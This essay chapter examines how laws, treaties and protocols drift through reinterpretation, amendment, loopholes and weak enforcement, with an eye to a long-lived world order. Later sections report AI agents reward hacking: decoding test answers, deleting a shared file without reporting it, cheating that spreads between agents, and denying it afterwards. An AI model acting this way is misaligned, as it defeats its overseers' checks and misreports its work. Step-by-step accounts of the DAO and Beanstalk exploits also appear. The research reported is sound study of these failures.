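In the 1980s, the US government tried to change the meaning of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, and several such bodies resisted. The treaty prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences that might include lasers in space.

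On 6 October 1985, Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, gave a broader reading of the treaty in a television interview. Under this reading, the two countries could develop and test, but not deploy, space-based defences that used "other physical principles", such as lasers. Records published by the State Department show that officials came to call this reading the "Legally Correct Interpretation".

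Objections came quickly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*, the Soviet government said such a programme would violate the treaty, and many European members of NATO opposed the new reading. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, complained that it would gut the treaty.

Reagan partly retreated within a week. In a directive of 11 October, *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985), he said the broad reading was "fully justified" because Soviet negotiators had resisted the stricter limits that Americans later claimed to have won. But he kept the programme within the narrow reading. In internal advice held in the State Department records, the arms control adviser Paul Nitze said the narrow reading left enough room for the planned five-year, $26 billion programme.

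The narrow reading still restricted testing. In the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger complained that the programme had redesigned one test, originally planned as an interception, so that it would miss. At another meeting, recorded in the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting*, he asked Reagan to restructure the programme immediately to follow the broad reading. Reagan instead ordered consultations with Congress and key allies in early 1987.

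By then the Senate had become the main obstacle. *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact* (Frye, 1986) described how senators had spent many months getting the negotiating records from a reluctant administration. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, defended the broad reading, but the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* reported that he had conceded that some officials implied the narrow one to the Senate before it approved the treaty. Senator Sam Nunn examined what the negotiators had intended, what the Senate had heard in 1972 and how both countries had behaved since, and found against the administration on all three. Late in 1987 Congress withheld money for tests that only the broad reading would have allowed.

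The dispute ended on 13 July 1993, when Bill Clinton's administration told the Senate that the narrow reading was correct and applied whatever technology a defence used. The administration also withdrew its predecessor's proposals to amend the treaty to allow five or six defence sites instead of one, according to its summary of the new policy, *Presidential Decisions on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Theater Ballistic Missile Defenses*. Eight years later, another president used the exit clause to withdraw from the treaty.

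The resistance worked, but a singleton would face less of it because it would have no rival like the Soviet Union to threaten a response and no allies to placate. It could still have a legislature that controls money and has its own access to the records. Nunn also had an advantage that would be gone after 500 years, because the treaty was only 15 years old and some of its negotiators were still alive to object.

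### When an abstention is not a veto

Another reinterpretation succeeded with almost no opposition. Under Article 27(3) of the United Nations Charter, Security Council decisions on substantive matters need "the concurring votes of the permanent members". The equally authoritative French text requires the votes of all five permanent members. An abstention is not a concurring vote, so by the plain wording it should block a decision.

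The Council has not treated an abstention as a veto since 1946, when it counted a resolution on Spain as adopted although the Soviet Union had abstained. In June 1950 it went further and recommended military help for South Korea while the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. The Soviet government called the decisions illegal, but it sent its delegate back in August.

South Africa later challenged the practice. The Council had asked the International Court of Justice about the legal effects of South Africa's continued presence in Namibia, and South Africa argued that the request was invalid because two permanent members had abstained. The court rejected this argument in 1971, holding that the Council had consistently treated voluntary abstentions as not blocking a decision and that the UN's members had generally accepted the practice.

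Governments had meanwhile amended the same paragraph of the Charter, raising the number of votes required from seven to nine when the Council grew from 11 members to 15 in 1965. They did not change the phrase about concurring votes, though the Council had been departing from its plain meaning for almost 20 years.

The new reading succeeded largely because it took nothing away from the permanent members. They could still stop a decision by voting no, and they could now abstain to let a decision they disliked pass without endorsing it. That probably made the Council more durable. The broad reading of the missile treaty, by contrast, would have helped one party and hurt the other. The abstention rule did hurt South Africa, but South Africa had no power to prevent it. In a singleton, a reading that suited the judges and the enforcers could prevail in the same way even if it harmed everyone else.

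### Amendment and its paradox

Formal amendment, unlike reinterpretation, lets everyone see which words changed, when, and who voted for the change. But a procedure that can change anything can presumably change itself, and the Danish philosopher Alf Ross argued in 1969 that this leads to a contradiction.

Suppose a constitution allows amendment only by a two-thirds vote. The legislature then uses a two-thirds vote to adopt a new rule that allows amendment only by a simple majority. The new rule is valid only because the old one authorised it, yet the two rules contradict each other. Ross could not accept an argument whose conclusion contradicted its premise, so he concluded that there must be an unwritten higher rule requiring people to obey the amending authority until it names a successor, and then to obey the successor.

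A simpler answer is to add dates to the rules, so that the old one governs until the legislature replaces it and the new one governs afterwards. The American philosopher Peter Suber, who wrote a book on the paradox in 1990, thought logic could not settle the matter. In his view, a new procedure is valid if people accept it as law, and they regularly do. He also invented Nomic, a game in which each move is a proposal to change the rules, including the rules about changing rules.

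Hart found a related puzzle in the British Parliament, which can make any law except one that its successors cannot repeal. It might instead have had the power to limit itself permanently, which it could use only once. Hart compared the puzzle to asking whether an omnipotent God can destroy his own omnipotence. He argued that which power a parliament has depends on what the system's officials accept, not on logic.

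Self-amendment matters for durability because a brief majority can use it to make later amendments easier or harder. A party that wins two thirds of the seats once could lower the threshold to a half, or raise it to nine tenths and protect its own laws for centuries. It can also leave the threshold alone and change who votes. South Africa's constitution required two thirds of both houses, sitting together, to change the voting rights of Coloured citizens in the Cape. In 1955 the government nearly doubled the size of the Senate and filled it with supporters, and the next year it reached two thirds.

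Some constitutions try to prevent any majority from changing certain provisions. Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law, adopted in 1949 with the collapse of the Weimar Republic in mind, forbids amendments that affect the federal system or basic principles such as human dignity and democracy. The article does not explicitly protect itself, so a legislature might try to repeal it first and then amend the rest. Most German lawyers think it protects itself by implication. Even so, another article of the Basic Law lets the German people adopt a new constitution.

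An unamendable clause also strengthens its interpreters. In 1970 Germany's Constitutional Court held, by five votes to three, that Article 79(3) permitted an amendment that let the government tap telephones without court review. India's Supreme Court went further in 1973, holding by seven votes to six that Parliament could not amend the constitution's "basic structure", although the text contains no such limit. Legislators who disagree with an ordinary ruling can change the law, but when a court rules on an unamendable clause, they have no lawful way to override the ruling. This gives the court something close to the absolute authority that Hoadly described.

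Easy amendment avoids that problem, but it can replace even more of a text than it did in Norway. Hungary adopted a communist constitution in 1949. In 1989, reformers and the ruling party negotiated a democratic constitution and enacted it as an amendment to the old one. Hungarians joked that the only surviving provision was the one naming Budapest the capital. The constitution formally lasted 62 years, until the end of 2011, under two opposite systems of government. The flexibility that Elkins and colleagues linked to longer-lasting constitutions may therefore do little to preserve what the founders wanted.

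### How AI systems read the same rules

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues told the language model GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. A passenger told the model about a deadly epidemic and a lockdown. When a couple then asked to go to the lobby, the model locked them in the lift for their own safety. After being told that some time had passed, it judged that keeping them there would do more harm than good and let them out.

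He and colleagues then asked five other models to apply 56 principles adapted from a constitution Anthropic published for its model Claude in 2023. Each model read real conversations with a chatbot and judged whether the chatbot's answers complied. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those, including a requirement to show "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of the conversations.

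Giving all five models the same method of interpretation reduced the disagreement. The researchers adapted 12 methods from legal practice, such as reading a rule narrowly or according to its purpose, and tried them on the five most disputed principles. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no method to follow. But no single method worked best for every principle, and for some, only a few helped.

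Rewording the principles also helped. For this experiment, one model played 12 readers, each using a different method, while another model revised the wording. If a share p of the readers thinks that an answer complies, their disagreement is

−p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The score is 0 when all 12 agree and 1 when they split evenly. The principle that answers must "minimize overall threats to humanity" scored 0.413 on average, about what one dissenter in every conversation would produce. The revised version, which required answers to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", scored 0.033, equivalent to one dissenter in about one conversation in 12. The other four principles also scored below 0.1.

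Some of this agreement arose because the revised principles required less. One principle originally required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while the revision only forbade promoting or condoning them. An answer that never mentions torture clearly satisfies the revision but may not satisfy the original. Most of the seven people who reviewed the change saw no substantial shift in meaning. A singleton that rewrote its laws to make them easier to apply could weaken them in the same way without anyone intending it.

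The results also suggest that replacing an AI interpreter could change the law. A principle about equality and fair treatment produced the least disagreement when one model applied it by different methods, but it was one of the two most disputed among the five models. A model's consistency with itself is therefore weak evidence of how its successor will read the same text.

These were fairly small models, and much stronger ones now exist. They also had to answer yes or no without explanation, and could not consult precedents or one another. AI judges on a court could explain their answers and consult both, and would probably agree more often. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) notes that law has established processes for resolving disputes about its meaning, which moral principles lack. Such a process would give the order a single answer at any given time,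 though later judges could still move away from it.

### What a ruler can change openly

A ruler can abandon a policy without arguing that his old orders always meant something else. His subordinates must interpret his orders, but he can correct them, as the living legislator in Hoadly's exception. Reinterpretation is therefore a minor danger to an agent-based order while its ruler is alive and well informed.

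The same freedom makes a change in the ruler's own aims more dangerous. An absolute ruler who wanted to test a missile defence would order the tests. Reagan wanted a missile defence, had a legal opinion in his favour and commanded the agencies that would have run the tests, but he still kept to a reading of the treaty that he thought too strict.

A ruler who changes the law openly takes a risk, because everyone learns of the change at once. This gives the people it harms the shared signal that Weingast's groups need to resist together. A court that shifts a text's meaning a little with each decision may never give its opponents such a signal, so it might end up further from its starting point than a king would dare to go in one step.

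Rulers' successors often need to pretend that little has changed, too. While Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy, the Communist Party kept Mao Zedong Thought as its official doctrine. In 1981 the party reconciled the two by distinguishing the doctrine from the mistakes Mao had made in his later years. Mao was dead by then and could not correct how others interpreted his words.

A text does give people something to return to. Clinton's administration could restore the narrow reading of the missile treaty because its text and the records from 1972 still existed. Hoadly urged Christians to go back to the words of the New Testament some 1,600 years after they were written. A ruler whose aims have drifted for that long cannot recover them in a similar way unless someone has kept a copy of his earlier mind and has the authority to consult it.

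## Loopholes in treaties and in software protocols

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited the German army to 100,000 men and barred it from having tanks or military aircraft, but did not mention rockets. In the early 1930s, while the treaty was still in force, the army began paying for rocket research, which led to the V-2 missiles that hit London in 1944. The treaty's drafters had not thought of rockets, so the army could fund this research without anyone reinterpreting the text.

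### Why rules leave gaps

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not cover everything that might happen. The political scientist Justin Key Canfil (2026) points out in *Convergent Flexibility* that every law and treaty is incomplete, since its drafters cannot list inventions that nobody has made yet. Some gaps are deliberate. Drafters may put off a difficult subject to finish the rest, and a government secretly working on a weapon may push for wording that leaves it out.

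International law generally lets states do whatever it does not prohibit, which makes gaps in its rules matter more. Lawyers call this the Lotus principle, after the *Lotus*, a French steamer that collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas in 1926, killing eight people. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch, and France objected that no rule gave Turkey the right to do so. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1927 that Turkey didn't need such a rule, because no rule forbade the prosecution.

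For dangerous technologies, a world constitution could permit only what it lists, instead of permitting everything it doesn't ban. That would close many gaps, but it would also ban every harmless invention until an official approved it, and much would then depend on that official.

### General words and vague words

Political scientists have usually assumed that precise rules are easier to enforce and harder to evade than imprecise ones. Canfil thinks this assumption confuses vagueness with generality. A vague word, such as "high" or "excessive", has no clear boundary, so each side can read it in its own favour. A general word, such as "vehicle", covers a wide category, and people can often agree that a new thing belongs to it. The test is whether one can say that one thing is a type of another, as a car is a type of vehicle.

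He illustrates this with Hart's park. In 1885, a ban on horse-drawn carriages would have kept out carts and allowed prams, as its drafters probably wanted. But it would not have covered the first "horseless carriage", which appeared a year later. A ban on vehicles would have covered it, because nearly everyone would agree that a car is a vehicle. Hart's doubtful cases, such as the toy car, show that a general word can also be vague in some cases. Canfil accepts this, but expects general wording to favour the stricter reading of a prohibition, while vagueness makes both readings plausible.

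### A satellite and 450 lawyers

Canfil tested the theory on 450 law students and practising lawyers recruited through national security law societies at five American law schools. He asked them to imagine the year 2039, when every country has joined an Orbital Convention that allows each country 1,000 "restricted" satellites and any number of "permitted" ones. One country has used up its restricted quota and invented a new satellite, XNS, which it can launch lawfully only if XNS counts as permitted.

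Canfil randomly varied three things. XNS had either a fairly ordinary orbit around the Earth or a never-repeating path shaped by the combined gravity of the Earth, Sun and Moon. The treaty defined restricted satellites in either specific terms, such as "planetary barycenter", or looser ones, such as "gravitational centerpoint". The lawyers advised either a neutral registration office or the government that had invented XNS and wanted permission to use it.

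Each lawyer classified the satellite, gave a level of confidence and wrote a legal brief, with about $25,000 in prizes on offer. Canfil combined the first two answers into a seven-point score, with positive numbers for "restricted" and negative numbers for "permitted". He then fitted this model:

Y = α + β₁N + β₂S + ζ(N × S) + β₃G

Here Y is the score, N is 1 for the novel orbit, S is 1 for the specific text and G is 1 for the government client. The term ζ measures how much the effect of the specific text changes when the orbit is novel.

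Specific wording made the lawyers 1.659 points surer that the treaty restricted the satellite in the ordinary orbit, but less sure in the novel orbit. Canfil reports a coefficient of −4.837 for specific wording combined with the novel orbit. If this is ζ, as it appears to be from the model, lawyers' scores for the same satellite were about 3.2 points lower under the specific text than under the general text. Under the general text, lawyers leaned towards restriction for both orbits.

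Working for the government changed the score by −0.272, which is too little to distinguish from chance. But the client affected the reasons lawyers gave for restriction. Neutral advisers relied more on the plain meaning of the text, while the government's advisers warned that an implausible reading would damage its credibility.

The finding about specific wording is strong, since the effect was very large and Canfil had predicted it. The finding about clients is weaker, because the lawyers could win a prize by impressing a law professor, whereas a real adviser may have to please a minister. Canfil acknowledges that some governments ask lawyers only to justify decisions already made. The experiment also never tested vague wording alone. The looser treaty had two general provisions and two vague ones, so the experiment shows only that general wording can outweigh some vagueness.

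### Novichok and tear gas

Canfil also compares two treaties on chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is about 200 pages long and includes lists of particular chemicals. Soviet scientists had secretly developed novichok, a family of nerve agents that was on none of the lists. In March 2018 the former Russian double agent Sergei Skripal and his daughter nearly died of novichok poisoning in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed Russia.

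Canfil writes that the treaty's members could not find Russia in breach because novichok was not on the lists, so they had to negotiate an amendment with Russia, which had invented it. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two broad families of chemicals, which by one estimate covered at least 300 billion possible molecules. Russia's counterproposal would have covered seven molecules in those families. The amended lists took effect in June 2020. Two months later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was not on the new lists.

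This account overstates the gap in the treaty. Article II counts any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon, listed or not, unless it is for a purpose the treaty permits. Poisoning Skripal with novichok was therefore already illegal, and Russia denied doing it instead of arguing that it was lawful. The lists mainly determine which chemicals governments must declare and inspectors must monitor. The general prohibition covered novichok even though the lists did not, which fits Canfil's theory better than his own version of the case does. The case is also a warning about orders that rely on inspection, because inspectors need to know what to look for even when the prohibition is general.

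Canfil's other case is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which has fewer than 350 words. It condemns the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of all similar materials. In March 1965 news broke that American and South Vietnamese forces had used new, more powerful kinds of tear gas in combat. American officials replied that tear gas was more humane than ordinary weapons and that police forces everywhere used it. But the protocol made no exception for gases not meant to kill, and even close allies objected.

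The United States had signed the protocol but never ratified it. When Richard Nixon's administration decided to ratify it, a 1969 review found that opinion probably favoured the stricter reading. Among US allies, only Australia and Portugal would openly support the American reading. In 1975 President Gerald Ford renounced the first use of tear gas in war, apart from some defensive uses to save lives, and the United States joined the protocol. Ford presented the renunciation as national policy and did not concede that the protocol required it. The general wording still changed a superpower's conduct, although it took ten years. Allies and foreign critics did much to bring this about, as in the dispute over the missile treaty, and a singleton would have neither.

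Canfil's theory seems to conflict with the finding that detailed constitutions last slightly longer, but both could be right. Few constitutions last long enough for many inventions to make them outdated, and in the meantime detail may do more good than harm. An order meant to last thousands of years would face far more inventions, at least until technology stopped advancing.

Suppose an important new technology appears every ten years, and each has a 50% chance of falling outside a specific rule and a 5% chance of falling outside a general one. Over a century, the specific rule has about a 0.1% chance of covering all ten technologies, and the general rule has about a 60% chance. Over 1,000 years, the general rule's chance of covering all 100 drops to about 0.6%. Even if real rules do much better than these made-up figures, a long-lived order will need a way to fix gaps in its rules.

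### The DAO

Software seems to avoid some of these difficulties, because a program produces a result for every input it accepts and nobody has to argue over what its words mean. In 2016 a fund called The DAO, short for decentralised autonomous organisation, ran as a program on Ethereum, a ledger that thousands of computers maintain together and whose currency is ether. Investors exchanged ether worth about $150 million for tokens that let them vote on what to fund. The fund's terms said its code was the agreement and that no explanation in ordinary language could change it.

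An investor who disagreed with the majority could leave and take a share of the money into a new fund. On 17 June 2016 an attacker exploited this exit:

1. The attacker, who held some tokens, asked to leave.
2. The program calculated the attacker's share and moved that much ether to a new fund.
3. Before reducing the attacker's balance to zero, it made a payment to a program that the attacker had written. Receiving the payment let that program run.
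4. The attacker's program asked to leave again. The balance had not changed, so The DAO moved the same share a second time.
5. The cycle repeated many times before The DAO updated the balance.

Someone with a share of 100 ether who repeated the cycle 30 times would get 3,000 ether. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million, which was roughly a third of the fund. In an open letter, someone signing as "The Attacker" argued that this was legitimate because the code allowed it, a strong argument under the fund's own terms.

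The code also prevented the new fund from paying out for about four weeks. Ethereum's developers first planned to freeze the stolen ether, but dropped the idea after other programmers found that it would make the whole network vulnerable to attack. They then wrote a new version of the software that would move the ether to where the investors could reclaim it. Holders of only around a twentieth of all ether took part in an informal vote on the change, and those with about 87% of that ether supported it. On 20 July most of the people who ran Ethereum's computers switched to the new software. A minority kept the old version, on which the attacker still had the ether, and that version survives as Ethereum Classic.

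The DAO's code was supposed to have final authority, but the people who decided which software to run overruled it to undo what most of them saw as a theft. They could have used the same power for something much worse. Hobbes's objection that law is only words and paper without people to enforce it applies to code as well.

They also ended up with two ledgers. Two currencies can coexist, but if half the world kept the old version of its supreme law and half adopted a new one, the global order would no longer be a singleton.

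### Beanstalk and the borrowed majority

The DAO's investors hadn't meant anyone to be able to withdraw the same share twice. The attacker of Beanstalk, another program on Ethereum, used its voting procedure much as its designers had written it. Beanstalk issued a currency meant to stay worth one dollar. People who deposited money received votes on changes to the program. An emergency proposal could take effect after one day with two thirds of the votes.

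On 16 April 2022 the attacker submitted a proposal that would hand over Beanstalk's deposits, along with another to give $250,000 to Ukraine. The next day, the attacker took out a flash loan, which requires no collateral but which the borrower must repay within the same transaction. Otherwise the ledger cancels the whole transaction, including the loan, so the lender takes very little risk.

In a single transaction, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion, deposited it, received more than two thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, took the deposits and repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, and the attacker kept somewhat less than half. At a typical fee of 0.09%, borrowing $1 billion would have cost about $900,000.

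Designers can prevent this attack by counting only votes that people held before the proposal was made. Beanstalk's team went further. By the time it reopened the program in August, it had replaced direct voting on code changes with joint approval by a small group, so people outside the code ended up in charge of it, as with The DAO.

The DAO's four-week wait helped because it began after the theft and gave people time to respond. Beanstalk's one-day wait didn't help, because it came before the attacker had any votes, when the proposal seemed unable to pass. The attacker then held a majority for only seconds, so nobody had time to organise against it.

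### What a proof guarantees

Programmers can sometimes prove that a program has no flaw of a given kind. A formal proof has the form:

If the assumptions A hold, every possible run of program P satisfies specification S.

A proof covers every case, not only the ones testers try, and a computer can check each step. A good specification for The DAO would have required that nobody could withdraw more than their share. Anyone who tried to prove that the program met this requirement would have got stuck where it paid out before updating the balance.

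A proof might not have saved Beanstalk. If the specification said that two thirds of the votes could pass an emergency proposal, the program satisfied it. To write a specification that ruled out the attack, the designers would have had to realise that people could borrow votes, and then they could have fixed the program without a proof. The cryptographer Matthew Green argues in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a machine-checked proof is only as useful as the statement it proves, and that it often takes human experts to tell whether that is the right statement.

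Machine-checked proofs remove many errors. *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* (2021) describes a safety flaw in EPaxos, a protocol that lets several computers agree on a shared record. Researchers found the flaw several years after the protocol was published, although its designers had published a formal specification and a proof by hand. *A Formally Verified Protocol for Log Replication with Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020) reports two flaws found only when a computer rejected steps in a proof that had looked correct on paper. One would have let an attacker take genuine signatures from one part of the process and reuse them in another.

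The errors that remain in formally verified software tend to be outside the proof. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems whose main parts had machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Some crashed servers or gave users wrong results, and others undermined the proofs' guarantees. Most of the bugs were where proved code met unproved code, such as the software that handled files and network messages. A developer might assume in a proof, for example, that no message arrives twice, but on a real network some do.

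CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine instructions), has a similar record. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that it has had far fewer bugs than ordinary compilers, and none in the parts its developers had verified. The bugs were in the specification and in unverified parts that were assumed to be correct, and most were in the last step, which writes out the instructions.

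Fonseca's results are encouraging in one way, because a tool the researchers built to focus on these boundaries could find 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. But the boundaries of a world order would be much harder to manage. Suppose a treaty limits the number of advanced computer chips in each country, and a verified program adds up reports from sensors in every data centre. The proof could guarantee that the total is correct if every data centre has a sensor and every sensor is accurate, but it could not reveal a data centre built in secret.

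### When an assumption expires

An assumption can also seem safe for decades and then fail. Verified protocols usually rely on digital signatures to show who sent an instruction. Anyone can check a signature, but forging one should require solving a mathematical problem that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. Proofs about such protocols generally assume the problem is hard. The main evidence for this is that many capable people have tried and failed to solve it.

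On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had "always existed" and were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the statement leaves open whether the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, the mathematics behind the signatures that authorise bitcoin payments.

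The protocols that relied on this cryptography had therefore never been as secure as their designers believed. They had survived because nobody who wanted to break them knew how. Long survival is good evidence of security only if future attackers are no more capable than past ones, and AI has made that assumption much less reliable.

The companies advised everyone to move to newer standards, which rest on different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses. The US government chose these standards for their resistance to quantum computers. They may well last, but newer schemes can fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme also designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack did not affect any system in practical use.

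If a world order ran on a protocol and an attacker could forge the digital signatures needed to amend its rules, the software would carry out the forged amendment as it would a real one. The order could protect itself by replacing its cryptography in time, but only if someone had the authority to do that. A protocol that nobody could change would keep its weaknesses forever, while giving a person or group the power to change it would make the order's safety depend on them as well as on the code.

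It also matters who discovers a weakness first. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about their findings, restricted access to them, and are moving their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027. For a time, only a few people knew what they had found. In a singleton, the enforcers would probably have the best AI, so they would be among the most likely to find such a weakness, and they might prefer to keep it secret.

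### How a ruler closes a gap

In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi offered a bounty for dead rats and accepted a tail as proof. Officials soon noticed live rats without tails. People were cutting off the tails and letting the rats go to breed, and some were raising rats for the bounty. The government cancelled the scheme, which it could do without proving that anyone had broken a rule or getting the breeders' consent.

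A ruler can close almost any loophole this quickly, and can punish people for defeating the purpose of an order even if they obeyed its wording. Plato saw this advantage in the physician who can change his own prescription. But punishing people who obeyed the wording makes the law hard to predict, since nobody can be sure that doing so will keep them safe. The ruler also has to notice the loophole. A tailless rat is easy to spot, but a governor who falsifies statistics to meet a target may not be.

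AI subordinates would give a ruler the same trouble. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that it can develop during training, when a model learns whatever behaviour earns a high score, including behaviour its developers never wanted. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which test it was taking, found the encrypted answers on the internet and decoded them.

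In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) states that the company, which tests AI systems for safety, used 25 scenarios and ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

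| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the differences between the best and worst models are far too large to be due to chance, which suggests that developers can do a great deal to reduce cheating.

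Even a low rate of cheating can add up. An agent that cheated in 0.8% of tasks, independently each time, would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks and would almost certainly do so in 1,000. Most of those cheats might be trivial, and real work may offer fewer opportunities than a test designed to detect cheating, but a government would give its agents millions of tasks.

Stricter instructions help only up to a point. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning against cheating, the models cheated 33.0% of the time. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden methods and said that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced the rate to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under those instructions, and four cheated more under at least one of the warnings than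 with none. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the system that ran the test. In part, the agents simply disobeyed their instructions. The change of method more closely resembles the novichok case, in which a list of forbidden items left others available.

A loophole that one agent discovers can also spread to others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents could see an empty record of their teammates' work, 33% cheated in the first round. When they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, and when they saw that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. A ruler who publicly punished one official for using a loophole might therefore teach it to the rest.

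A ruler also can't rely on agents to admit to cheating. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

### When the ruler's own goal has a loophole

A human ruler can recognise a loophole because he knows what he wanted. If he offers a bounty for rat tails, he can tell when people are exploiting it because he knows he wanted fewer rats. An AI ruler's goal comes from its makers, who had to express it through instructions, examples or rewards. If what they expressed differs from what they meant, the AI may pursue what they expressed. For example, if they trained it to keep people safe but measured safety by reported injuries, it might make injuries harder to report. It would not see this as a loophole,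 and if it was the supreme authority, nobody could overrule it.

This differs from value drift because the AI's goal could stay the same. The safeguards against drift would make the problem worse, since backups, resets and votes among copies would all restore the original goal, including its mistake.

An AI that understood and cared about what its makers meant would not have this problem. It could correct a badly worded instruction as readily as a wise human ruler, and faster than any legislature. The low cheating rates of the best current models are some evidence that developers can train AIs to behave this way. But Gray Swan's researchers knew what each task was for and could recognise cheating. People could not judge an AI ruler's policies as easily if they took a century to work or depended on science that no human understood.

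A rule-based order has an advantage here if its members keep the power to amend the rules. People who lose from a treaty loophole usually know it and can demand a change, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did. Under an AI ruler they could complain, but the ruler would decide whether there was anything to fix.

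## How enforcement weakens over time

People who want to close a loophole may fail because others gain from it. A rule can also stop working without anyone finding a way around it, because the world has changed since it was written or because its enforcers have stopped checking. An order can end in practice this way while all its provisions remain legally in force.

### Leaving a rule alone

The US federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009. By 2025 rising prices had reduced what it could buy by about a third, although Congress had not cut it. Political scientists call this policy drift. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker 2004) defined it as a change in how a policy operates or in its effects without a significant change in its structure.

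His example is a 1974 US law that dealt mainly with company pensions. One little-noticed clause exempted employers' self-funded health plans from state regulation. Employers rushed to set up such plans, partly to avoid sharing medical costs with other firms, and states found it harder to help the growing number of people without insurance. To keep the exemption, employers only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which was fairly easy because they lobbied well and few people understood the subject.

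*A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) describes how Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party avoided reallocating parliamentary seats as people moved from the countryside to the cities. Rural votes came to count for more than urban ones, which helped the party stay dominant.

Enforcement can drift in the same way. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) includes among its examples of drift agencies whose number of inspectors does not grow as fast as the population or the activities they regulate. Suppose a world government starts with enough inspectors to visit every factory once a year, and the number of factories grows by 2% a year while the number of inspectors stays the same. After 35 years, inspectors visit each factory once every two years on average, and after 350 years, about once every thousand years.

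For a long time this might have no visible effect. Let g be what a factory owner gains each year by breaking the rules, F the penalty if an inspector comes, and p the yearly chance of a visit. The owner does better to obey as long as

pF ≥ g

If the penalty is ten times the gain, owners have reason to obey until p falls below 10%, which takes about 116 years. Then they all have reason to start cheating at about the same time. Few violations would have been recorded before then, so anyone who asked for more inspectors would have had trouble justifying the request.

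### Vetoes and discretion

Hacker agrees with Mahoney and Thelen that drift is most likely where many people can veto a formal change, but they disagree about how it depends on the discretion of the officials who apply the rule. Hacker expects drift when these officials have little discretion, since officials with more could adapt an old policy themselves. Mahoney and Thelen expect it when officials have a lot, probably because they can then neglect the rule. Both could be right about different failures. A fixed wage loses its value even if officials apply it faithfully, while a duty to inspect factories "regularly" can lapse because officials neglect it.

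If vetoes cause drift, protecting a constitution from amendment also exposes it to drift. All five permanent members of the Security Council must ratify any amendment to the United Nations Charter. The same five seats have been permanent since 1945, when European empires still ruled most of Africa. Faude and Karlsrud see such drift, in which an organisation is gridlocked while circumstances change, as one of the two main developments in global governance. Easier amendment would reduce drift, but would also make it easier to rewrite nearly all of a constitution, as Hungary's 1989 amendments did.

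Drafters can make some rules update automatically, for example by linking a wage to prices. This works only for changes that somebody foresaw and can measure.

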